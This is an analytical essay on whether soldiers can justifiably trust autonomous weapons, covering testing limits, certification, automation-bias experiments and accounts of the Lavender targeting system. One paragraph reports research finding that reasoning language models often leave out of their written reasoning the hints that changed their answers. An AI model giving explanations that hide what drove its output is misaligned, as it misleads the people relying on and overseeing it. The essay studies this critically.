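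Suppose engineers improve the radar-hunting drone in two stages. The original attacks any vehicle that emits the signal. A soldier who knows this can stay safe by keeping her own radar off and staying away from the enemy's. The second version also plans. If the enemy switches off its radars, the drone estimates where the vehicles have gone and chooses a route and which vehicle to attack first. The soldier no longer knows whether her parked lorry might look like a target. The third version also learns. After each mission, its software changes the features it uses to recognise vehicles, so even a soldier who understood the drone last month may now be wrong about it.

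Roff and Danks distinguish planning autonomy, which the second drone has, from learning autonomy, which the third adds. A planning system works out a series of steps towards a goal. It can surprise people, as a chess program can surprise its programmers, but its method of choosing may stay the same throughout, so engineers could rerun a mission to find out why it acted as it did. A learning system changes its method in response to experience. Roff and Danks add that human ideas of reasons, beliefs and desires may not fit these machines, especially those that learn.

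Principles into Practice's *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training tool for British defence staff, explains the argument with a different contrast, between predictable autonomy, which follows predefined rules, and adaptive autonomy, which learns. The second drone fits neither category, because it follows fixed rules but is still hard to predict. This omission matters because an army can stop a weapon from learning in the field and retrain its soldiers after each update, but it can't remove the surprises that come from planning unless it gives up the planning as well.

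### Three ways to build trust

In their slides, Roff and Danks list three changes that could enable soldiers to trust an autonomous weapon: a specialist handler, training with the whole unit, and a new process for developing and acquiring weapons. They suggest that armed forces may need all three.

Principles into Practice attributes a different set of three proposals to the 2018 paper: better training programmes, transparent design and continuous evaluation. Both lists include training, and transparent design could form part of a new development process, but the British list doesn't mention a handler. The tool then uses the same three headings to describe the Ministry of Defence's own rules on AI from November 2024, so the proposals may have been adapted to fit those rules. Roff and Danks produced the slides themselves, so the slides are better evidence of what they meant.

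The handler would work with the weapon much as a military dog handler works with a dog. Handlers learn how their dog behaves when it is tired, excited or unsure, and can tell the rest of the squad what it is likely to do. The other soldiers don't have to understand the dog, because they can trust the handler. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) develops this idea into a general approach for AI in areas such as war and medicine. He wants people to think of themselves as handlers of autonomous systems instead of "users" or "deployers", partly because this makes it clearer that they are responsible for the results.

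Deane Baker makes a related comparison in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, which Principles into Practice summarises. If a dog unexpectedly attacks someone, its owner is still accountable for the harm, so people can be accountable for something they don't directly control. But an owner can be accountable for a dog she doesn't understand at all, so accountability alone wouldn't help the squad. They need a handler who knows what the weapon is likely to do.

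A weapon may be harder to get to know than a dog. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and can often see when one is about to bite, but a drone gives no such warning unless engineers build one in. A dog usually works close to its handler, while a drone may be several kilometres away. One software update could also change every drone in an army overnight and make much of their handlers' experience outdated. Wood accepts that dogs and weapons differ in many ways and treats the comparison only as a starting point.

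Under the second change, the whole unit would train with the weapon, either in basic training or on low-stakes missions. American experiments in 2019, part of the Squad X programme, support the idea. Infantry squads worked with ground and air vehicles that carried advanced sensors. According to *Building trust in human machine teams*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one of the main lessons was to include the AI when soldiers plan and rehearse a mission, so that they have to work out how far to trust it. CSET also warns that trust built into a system for one team may not carry over to new members or other kinds of mission.

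Roff and Danks's own argument implies a limit to training. If no training can cover every situation, soldiers have to learn why the weapon acts as well as what it did in each exercise. A few weeks may be enough with a new recruit, because his comrades already know a great deal about people and can guess from a few incidents how he will behave in other situations. They have no such background knowledge about a machine. Like the people who watched the classifier identify wolves, they could see the weapon succeed repeatedly and form the wrong idea of how it did so.

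The third change would make sure that everyone involved understood the weapon and its uses, starting during its development. Soldiers who will fight beside the weapon could, for example, tell its designers which of its actions they find hard to interpret. There is some evidence that the United States was neglecting this. CSET looked at descriptions of the US military's science and technology research and found the word "trust" in only 18 of 789 items on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI, though a project can improve trust without using the word. CSET also describes what such work might look like for self-driving supply trucks. Soldiers could ask the system "what if" questions, such as what a truck would do if it met an obstacle.

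A weapon's stated reasons would help soldiers understand it only if those reasons produced its behaviour. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, and a targeting system may work differently from a language model answering test questions. But the results show that a convincing explanation can omit the factor that changed the answer. Someone would have to check a weapon's explanations against its behaviour before soldiers relied on them, for instance by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the explanation changed with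 the action.

### What 300 successful tests can show

Armed forces usually test equipment to establish that it is reliable. Suppose engineers test a weapon 300 times and it never fails. If the tests are independent, the chance that a weapon with a 1 per cent failure rate passes all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. The engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

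As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

A failure limit of 1 per cent still allows ten failures in 1,000 attacks. Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 attacks would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, a large number for a weapon that destroys itself when it strikes.

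The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose the engineers ran all 300 trials in open country, and a tenth of the weapon's attacks in a war take place among buildings, where it fails half the time (invented figures). Even if it never fails in open country, it will fail in 5 per cent of its attacks overall, five times the limit the tests seemed to support. More trials in open country would not have revealed the problem.

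Engineers also cannot test every condition. Ten factors with two values each, such as day or night and rain or no rain, give 1,024 combinations, so 300 trials leave at least 724 untested. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, write that the range of situations testers would have to consider is immense, if not infinite. They accept that testers can try even conventional weapons in only a fraction of the conditions those weapons may meet, but AI-enabled weapons perform more complex tasks, and their failures are harder to predict.

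An enemy will also look for the conditions in which the weapon fails, so the situations it is used in during war are not a random sample of those it was tested in. Danks mentions that pieces of tape on a stop sign can make the software in some self-driving cars read it as a speed limit sign. The tape changes what the car's cameras see, so nobody has to break into its computer. An enemy would look for similar tricks to use against a weapon.

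Much also depends on what the testers count as a failure. Wood points out that a weapon could reliably find and hit enemy vehicles while taking no account of nearby civilians. A weapon with safeguards might strike less reliably because it sometimes holds its fire. The weapon without safeguards would then score higher on a test that counted only hits.

Regan and Davidovic recommend testing a weapon throughout its life, and again whenever it moves to a new environment or changes so much that it is effectively a new weapon. They also support gradual deployment, in which an army lets a weapon do riskier tasks unsupervised only as evidence builds up, much as hospitals do with junior doctors. This is sensible, but the evidence from each stage comes from easier tasks than those in the next.

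### Using the weapon only where it is predictable

If testing supports trust in familiar conditions, an army could try to use the weapon only in those conditions. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* makes a similar objection to sweeping arguments against these weapons. It accepts that unreliability should affect how, when and where armed forces use them, but denies that unreliability supports any blanket conclusion.

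Roff and Danks can accept much of this. Under tight enough restrictions, a weapon may become predictable enough for soldiers to treat as equipment, and step 2 of the argument would no longer apply to it. Danks says that engineers are very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but less good at building systems that can tell which context they are in or when it has changed. Someone else therefore has to notice when the weapon has moved outside the conditions for which the tests give good evidence. Danks wants a person to examine the system and its context and decide whether it should start its mission, since nobody may be able to recall it later. He prefers this to an off switch that works during the mission, because the enemy would try hard to trigger it.

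Restricting an autonomous weapon to familiar conditions works best where those conditions change slowly and the enemy can do little to change them. It also removes some of the appeal of autonomy, since armed forces want an adaptive weapon mainly for situations they haven't foreseen.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on a person or thing. Someone may well feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, because she trusted the friend to take her into account, but if her shelf collapses it would only make sense for her to be annoyed. On this view, soldiers can rely on a weapon but can't trust it, however well they understand it, so Roff and Danks are asking for something impossible.

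Others use the word "trust" more broadly. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that people can trust an AI system by having certain expectations of its behaviour, without attributing intentions or morality to it. Cools and Maathuis's review of 45 studies, *Trust or Bust* (2024), reports that what trust requires depends on how people see the weapon. If they see it as a mere tool, reliability and predictability are enough, but if they see it as a moral agent, they set a higher threshold. Wood doubts that people mean only one thing by trust. He draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that ordinary people's words for trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up "performance trust" and the other two "moral trust". People mostly judge machines on performance, but Wood thinks they sometimes have good reason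 to consider moral trust too.

Roff and Danks's argument does not depend on the word "trust". Soldiers need good reason to expect a weapon to behave acceptably in situations that nobody has tested. The weapon's record supports that expectation only in situations like those already in the record, but understanding what drives its behaviour could support it in others. A philosopher who distinguishes trust from reliance can call what soldiers need "well-founded reliance" without changing any of the argument's five steps.

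The objection does show that a weapon can't give soldiers everything they get from a comrade. A soldier who trusts a friend to come back for her believes that he cares whether she lives. Even if she understood a drone's software completely, she could have no reason to believe that the drone cares. The three remedies could at most help her form accurate expectations.

### Certification instead of trust

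Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the demand for meaningful human control is too vague and possibly a distraction. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. She doesn't discuss Roff and Danks, but her proposal suggests that soldiers might not need to understand the weapon themselves.

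Cummings starts with two human mistakes. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Faulty maps had contributed to an error in the coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away, and reviewers missed the error. The pilots had to identify a moving target under time pressure, while the planners of the bombing had a fixed target.

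Cummings wants certification at two levels. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Manufacturers and the armed forces would then have to show that the weapon is more likely than a human to identify and attack the target successfully, while adapting to changes on the battlefield and following the rules of engagement. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. For targets that move or appear suddenly, she would require proof that the weapon was significantly better than people. She would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

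Certification would let soldiers rely on the judgement of others, as parachutists do when they jump with parachutes that someone else has packed and inspected. Step 3 therefore has a gap, because a soldier may be able to trust the inspectors without being able to predict or understand the weapon. Inspectors who have access to the software and years to study it are also more likely to understand the weapon than a platoon that has just received it.

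But the inspectors also need good grounds for certifying a weapon. If they rely on tests, their certificate has the same limits as the tests. In 2019, Cummings admitted that engineers didn't know how to test these systems for possible errors and couldn't predict with much confidence how they would perform in unforeseen conditions. She cites, for example, a recognition program that failed on ordinary vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus on its side. Cools and Maathuis report significant improvements in object recognition since then, but add that the software can still perform poorly in complex environments and on tasks unlike those in its training.

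Even if a weapon makes fewer mistakes than people on average, that might not be enough for nearby soldiers either. Suppose pilots misidentify four vehicles in 100 and a weapon misidentifies two. Troops on the ground can take extra care in fog if that is when pilots make most of their mistakes, but they may not realise they are in danger if the weapon's mistakes happen when a vehicle is lying at an odd angle. A certificate would be more useful to them if it listed the conditions in which the weapon was likely to fail.

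Regan and Davidovic take a position between that of Cummings and that of Roff and Danks. They want commanders and operators to trust a weapon only as far as its performance in a given context justifies, and to have confidence that it will operate in line with ethical principles. They think legal review and testing can partly provide this confidence if testers check whether the weapon complies with the laws of war as well as how accurate it is. That would help soldiers who can't study the software, but it would provide evidence only about the situations the testers had thought of.

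### Whom the armed forces use the weapon against

Roff and Danks's paper takes its title from "trust but verify", a phrase Ronald Reagan made famous in arms control talks with the Soviet Union. He explained that he would rather bet on American technology than on Soviet promises. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) retells this history to show that talk of trust can serve political ends.

The article examines British, American and Australian defence documents on robots and AI. It argues that the language of trust helps armed forces develop and adopt these systems, while questions about whom they will use them against, and for what purposes, are neglected. For example, an American defence advisory board wrote in 2016 that trust was "core" to the Department of Defense's success in adopting autonomy more widely. An institution that has already decided to adopt a technology can treat distrust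 as an obstacle to remove instead of a possible reason not to go ahead.

McFarland (2022) observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems* that diplomats discussing regulation have concentrated on control and have hardly mentioned relying on trust.

The criticism identifies a gap in Roff and Danks's argument that soldiers should not trust these weapons under current practice, but it doesn't refute the argument. They ask whether the soldiers who use a weapon can trust it, but the people it might kill have a different interest. Wood notes that a unit fighting another army might find a highly lethal drone very trustworthy, while a peacekeeping force might find the same drone deeply untrustworthy because it doesn't suit their mission. An army could give each drone an excellent handler, train whole units with it, and then use it in an unjust war, where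 its attacks could be wrong even if the soldiers were fully justified in trusting it.

### The soldier beside the weapon

Roff and Danks's argument and the tracing condition both require people to understand the weapon, but not necessarily the same people. For tracing, one person who understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it is enough, and that person could be an officer at a distant headquarters. Roff and Danks are concerned with the soldiers who have to fight beside the weapon, and the officer's understanding does little to help them unless it is passed on to them in time.

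A weapon could also pass Roff and Danks's test but fail the tracing condition. A platoon might know a weapon well enough to predict how it would react to almost anything, yet assume that the manufacturer would answer for any wrongful deaths, while the manufacturer assumed that the army would. A well-trained handler who accepted responsibility for the weapon and had the authority to refuse to use it could meet both demands.

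The radar-hunting drone does fairly well by Roff and Danks's standard. It doesn't make plans or learn, so their argument about adaptive weapons doesn't directly apply to it. Soldiers can treat it as equipment if someone has tested its sensor in similar conditions and told them which signal it targets, where it will search and when the search will end. They then know to keep their own radars off and to stay away from vehicles that might emit the signal. Without this information, they have no good reason to trust the drone, even if the commander who launched it does.

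But the drone is predictable partly because it ignores almost everything except the signal, which is also why it fails the tracking condition in a populated area. A version that could recognise civilians and break off its attack would be harder for nearby soldiers to predict. They would need to know how it identified a civilian and what it would do next. Roff and Danks's three remedies are meant to give them that knowledge.

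## Experiments and surveys on how people rely on military AI

Roff and Danks ask when soldiers would be justified in trusting a weapon. Experiments can test whether people actually trust military AI, and whether they still think for themselves after it makes a recommendation. The results bear on the disputes over whether automation bias makes a person's approval a formality, as Sharkey expects, and whether soldiers need to understand an adaptive weapon or can rely on its good record.

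The experiments don't settle either dispute. Soldiers and cadets have been more sceptical of AI advice than many critics expected. But in one experiment, most people who disagreed with a robot about whether a target was an enemy gave in to it, although its answers were guesses.

### What an approval rate can show

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: people reject a machine's advice although it is better than their own judgement. The same person can accept bad advice in some cases and reject good advice in others, so researchers need to know which recommendations were right. Suppose three officers each review 100 recommended targets, of which 90 are lawful (invented figures):

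| Officer | Lawful targets approved | Unlawful targets approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100 |
| Rejects ten at random | 81 of 90 (on average) | 9 of 10 (on average) | 90 |
| Checks the evidence | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90 |

The second and third officers have the same approval rate, but only the third is exercising judgement, so researchers can't distinguish between them by measuring only how often people accept a machine's advice.

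### Soldiers and cadets

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a close replica of a real decision-support system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding explanations to the system reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully.

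Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

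This is good evidence that soldiers don't approve whatever a computer suggests just because a computer suggested it. But a comparison with human advisers can't show whether the approvals were right. If officers approved 80 per cent of the strikes that people recommended and 70 per cent of those that software recommended, when only half of each were lawful, they would trust the software less than people and still approve far too many strikes. Similarly, explanations that make officers treat software more like a human analyst are an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to be treated that way.

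In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined responses to good and bad advice separately. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians came from nine countries, were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten trials, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most trials they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Whether the advice was right or wrong was random.

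The researchers looked for automation bias in the five easier trials, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. For trials where it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The rates would be higher still if the researchers had counted only participants whose first answer was right, because only they could switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

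Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure is less reliable because they count people as following advice only if they change their answer, and the number of trials suggests that they included people who already agreed with the AI. (With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, one would expect about 520 trials, and the analysis has 516.) A cadet who gave the right answer, received matching advice from the AI and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

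The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is more reliable evidence, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain it, though they say they can't prove this. The cadets knew more about AI and had scored higher in practice (77 per cent correct against the civilians' 52 per cent), but neither AI knowledge nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also took the test three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed it.

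Future Australian officers seem to have ignored simulated AI labels when deciding whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainees in 2024. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and used a mouse to aim a remote gun. The trainees had to protect colleagues on the screen, but could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, while others had labels that imitated the output of recognition software, such as a box around an object with its name. These labels could be right or wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly.

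The labels may still have had a moderate effect, because with only 81 people the estimates are too imprecise to exclude one. The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees could see for themselves what the person was holding.

The trainees also made mistakes when they ignored the software. In one set of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the person carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. Correct labels might have prevented some of those mistakes if the trainees had used them. According to Kahn and colleagues, the same danger arose in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct output from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

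### When people can't check the advice

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a larger survey reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, did the aircraft task. They changed their answer after about 23 per cent of the recommendations they received. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. The results roughly matched this expectation. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most.

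Horowitz and Kahn take the middle of the curve as a sign of automation bias, but their main measure counts changes to right and wrong answers together, so the survey is better evidence of who changes their answers than of who is wrong to change them. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time on AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. That could be sensible, since people who are bad at a task have more reason to take advice.

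It also shows that people relied on the AI slightly more when the task was harder. When they had less time or more of the aircraft was hidden, they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger effect. In its first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. The researchers first showed them the suffering that a mistaken strike could cause, including the deaths of children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and the participant chose again and then decided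 whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinions were random, though participants didn't know this. It told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they still changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and reversed the decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent initially to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In a second experiment, which had 423 participants according to the Houston Herald, people again gave in to virtual robots in most disagreements.

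The participants still used some judgment. They were more likely to change an answer if it was wrong, and to keep one they felt confident about. If they had changed right and wrong answers equally often, the same number of changes would have left only about 46 per cent correct. They were also less likely to change their answer if they had first identified the target as civilian, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

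Listening to the robot wasn't obviously foolish either. Someone who assumed that the robot was as accurate as they were, and had judged the image independently, would think a disagreement left the chances about even. But nothing supported this assumption, since participants never found out whether they or the robot had been right in earlier trials.

The 58.3 per cent can't be compared directly with the cadets' 8.3 per cent, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements and included cases in which the robot happened to be right. Still, the drone participants deferred far more than the Australian trainees, though both groups had heard that the machine could be wrong. This may be because the trainees could look at the person's hands, while the drone participants had only an uncertain memory of a symbol. The explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways,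 but it fits the small effect of difficulty in the nine-country survey.

If this is right, a warning that the software makes mistakes is little help to someone who has no other evidence. An officer who sees a tank on live video is in roughly the trainees' position, while one who sees only a name and a score from a program that has analysed phone records may be closer to the drone participants. Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't design their task to model real targeting, so it can't show how often an officer would defer to such a program.

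### What people's trust follows

The cadets' trust depended partly on how reliable they were told the adviser was. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still undergoing tests. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

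Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others, because the researchers had made all the advice right or wrong at random. The cadets were responding sensibly to a false description. Their behaviour partly supports Cummings, because it suggests that future officers would pay attention to a certificate. It also shows that a misleading certificate could do a lot of harm.

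American service members say they consider reliability too. In a survey experiment, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College varied nine attributes of military AI, covering how forces would use it, with what results and under what oversight. In *Trust but verify* (2024), which shares its title with Roff and Danks's paper, he reports that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a near-equal enemy. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight.

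In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) turned to AI that helps commanders make strategic decisions. In October 2023 he surveyed officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, and again found that technical, operational and oversight considerations all shaped their trust. This suggests that trust doesn't depend on reliability alone, since officers learn little from oversight about how often a system fails. Oversight may instead reassure them that somebody is checking the system or will answer for it.

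*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people believed them to be more prone to error than human-operated weapons. This creates some difficulty for Sparrow, whose argument from convention relies on most people seeing a robot attack as gravely disrespectful. If many people would accept autonomous weapons once convinced that they make fewer mistakes, the convention is less settled than his argument requires. He could reply that people may accept a weapon as the lesser evil and still find it degrading.

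Results from the United States may not hold elsewhere. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national survey experiment, points out that earlier experiments were almost entirely American and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have raised approval of the weapons.

None of these studies separates the two kinds of trust that Roff and Danks distinguish. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) comes closer. It reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, which varied how much autonomy a system had and measured trust in its reliability separately from interpersonal trust. They also measured how much people blamed a drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians. Because the two kinds of trust were measured separately, respondents could say that a weapon works well but that they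 don't trust it as they would a comrade. But the respondents were members of the public, not soldiers who had to work beside the weapon, and someone can report interpersonal trust in a machine without understanding it.

Holbrook's experiments suggest that trust can also grow without evidence that a system is reliable or an understanding of how it works. Participants had no record of the robot's accuracy and no account of how it reached its opinions, but those who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to give in to it. In the second experiment, people trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike. Participants seem to have relied on the robot's appealing manner in place of the missing evidence, which is a reason for designers to avoid giving a targeting system a personality.

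### What the designs leave out

In the aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. An army would probably not buy software that inaccurate, and reliable software may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets might therefore be worse at catching the errors of a system that was right 99 times out of 100, because they would have little reason to expect any.

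Participants in the experiments also make only a few decisions. The aircraft task had a time limit, but nobody was tired, under fire or behind on a quota, and no one could die. Real operators may take more care because lives are at stake, or less because they have already approved 50 targets that day. Press reports describe very fast approvals for Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, and that pace of work would be hard to reproduce in a short experiment.

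Most of the tasks involve recognition, such as telling a friendly aircraft from a hostile one. Someone who does this well may not be able to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The Israeli experiments did include collateral damage, but approving fewer strikes when more civilians would die is only part of that judgement. The aircraft experiments tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they miss a danger because the software gave no warning.

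People's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how they will act on its advice. The cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on a trust questionnaire, yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. Within each group, scores didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. Surveys such as Lushenko's can identify what soldiers care about, but an army shouldn't use them to estimate how soldiers will respond to an AI's recommendation in battle.

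In the aircraft, video and drone experiments, the researchers also controlled what the "AI" said. A current language model could answer an officer's questions and argue for its recommendation, which might help the officer find mistakes or might just make the model more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues mention research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

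### Which positions the findings help

Sharkey's claim that people are likely to accept a target that software proposes looks too general. Cadets usually kept their own answer when they could check it, and the Israeli personnel were warier of software than of human analysts. These findings support the view that a person may approve a machine's recommendation if that person has enough information, as Horowitz and Scharre's conditions require. Holbrook's results support Sharkey's claim in cases where the person can't check the recommendation. They are also evidence against treating a formal right to refuse as proof of control, since every participant had that right.

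The findings about testing and error rates suggest that reliability matters a great deal to people's trust, and the Israeli findings suggest that detailed information does too. But Roff and Danks could accept this and still say that some of the trust is misplaced. People can also have information about a particular target without understanding how the software will behave in a new situation. None of these experiments had soldiers work beside a weapon that made its own plans, so Roff and Danks's main claim remains untested.

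### Experiments that would decide more

An experiment on judgement would need officers who approve targets as part of their job, working full shifts with software that was nearly always right. Researchers would plant a few unlawful targets, some of them detectable from the file, and vary how long officers had to review each target. They would also vary whether the recommendation came from software or a human analyst, and score the officers as in the table of three officers above. If officers caught most of the detectable unlawful targets at a realistic pace, their approvals would involve real judgement and Sharkey's rule would be too strict. If they caught few even with an hour for each target, giving them more time would not solve the problem.

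Such an experiment would have to be large, because errors are rare. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, researchers could need 385 officers to review 100 targets each. That would produce around 385 errors, enough to estimate the share that officers miss to within about 5 percentage points.

Researchers would need a different test for the dispute about trust. They could simulate the version of the radar-hunting drone that plans its own route and chooses which vehicle to attack first. One group of soldiers would see its test record, a second would learn how it chooses, and a third would get an inspector's certificate listing the conditions in which it tends to fail. All three groups would then predict its behaviour and decide where it was safe to stand, first in familiar situations and then in new ones.

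If Roff and Danks are right, the second group should do best in the new situations. If the third group did equally well, soldiers could rely on inspectors instead of understanding the weapon themselves. If the first group also did as well as the second, a good record would justify more trust than Roff and Danks allow.

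## Systems that recommend targets: Lavender and Maven

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system and Maven an American one, so a person formally approves each strike. If control only required a person in the loop, both systems would be under human control. The test questions based on tracking and tracing are more demanding, because an approval counts for little if the officer would have given it no matter who was at the target. These questions are also hard to answer, since most of what the public knows about the two systems comes from unnamed officers, leaks to reporters and official denials.

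### What is known about Lavender

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirm that they use software to combine intelligence on members of armed groups. In November 2023, a month into the war in Gaza, they also acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly, according to an interview with the journalist Yuval Abraham that the AI Incident Database reprinted.

The more serious claims come from Abraham's own investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who had served in the war and worked with AI that generates targets, described a program called Lavender. It learned the characteristics of known militants, searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Four of the officers said that Lavender had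 marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, where the air force then bombed him.

The IDF rejected much of this in a reply to the Guardian newspaper:

| | The officers' account | The IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Scores people on how likely they are to be militants | Cross-references intelligence; no AI system predicts whether someone is a terrorist |
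| What a name on the list means | Enough for a strike, after a brief check | Not confirmation that the person is a lawful target |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target is a man | An independent examination by an analyst |
| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant in the first weeks | A separate assessment for each target |

The IDF's statements about what its directives require are compatible with the officers' accounts of what they did, since soldiers don't always follow directives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts partly consistent. But they contradict each other on whether the software makes predictions about people. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known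 militants. This counts against the IDF's denial, although he was talking about an operation in 2021 and the system may not have been Lavender.

The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. Several said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If both are right, many of those strikes came before the approval. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. Any verdict on Lavender therefore depends on how accurate the officers' accounts are.

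### What a 20-second check can catch

According to the officers, the army approved Lavender after staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that it had marked 90 per cent of them correctly. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so this isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths. One officer also said that 37,000 was a peak and that the number kept changing.

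The sample was large enough. A sample of 300 people, for example, would have a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points. A better reason to doubt the 90 per cent figure is that the check measured affiliation with Hamas, which is looser than membership of its military wing. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

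The officers also said that they lowered the score needed for a strike on days when they ran short of targets. To take invented figures, suppose that 90 per cent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people are militants, and that a lower threshold adds 10,000 more people, of whom 60 per cent are militants. The longer list would be 80 per cent accurate, so the accuracy measured in the original sample would no longer apply to the list that officers were using.

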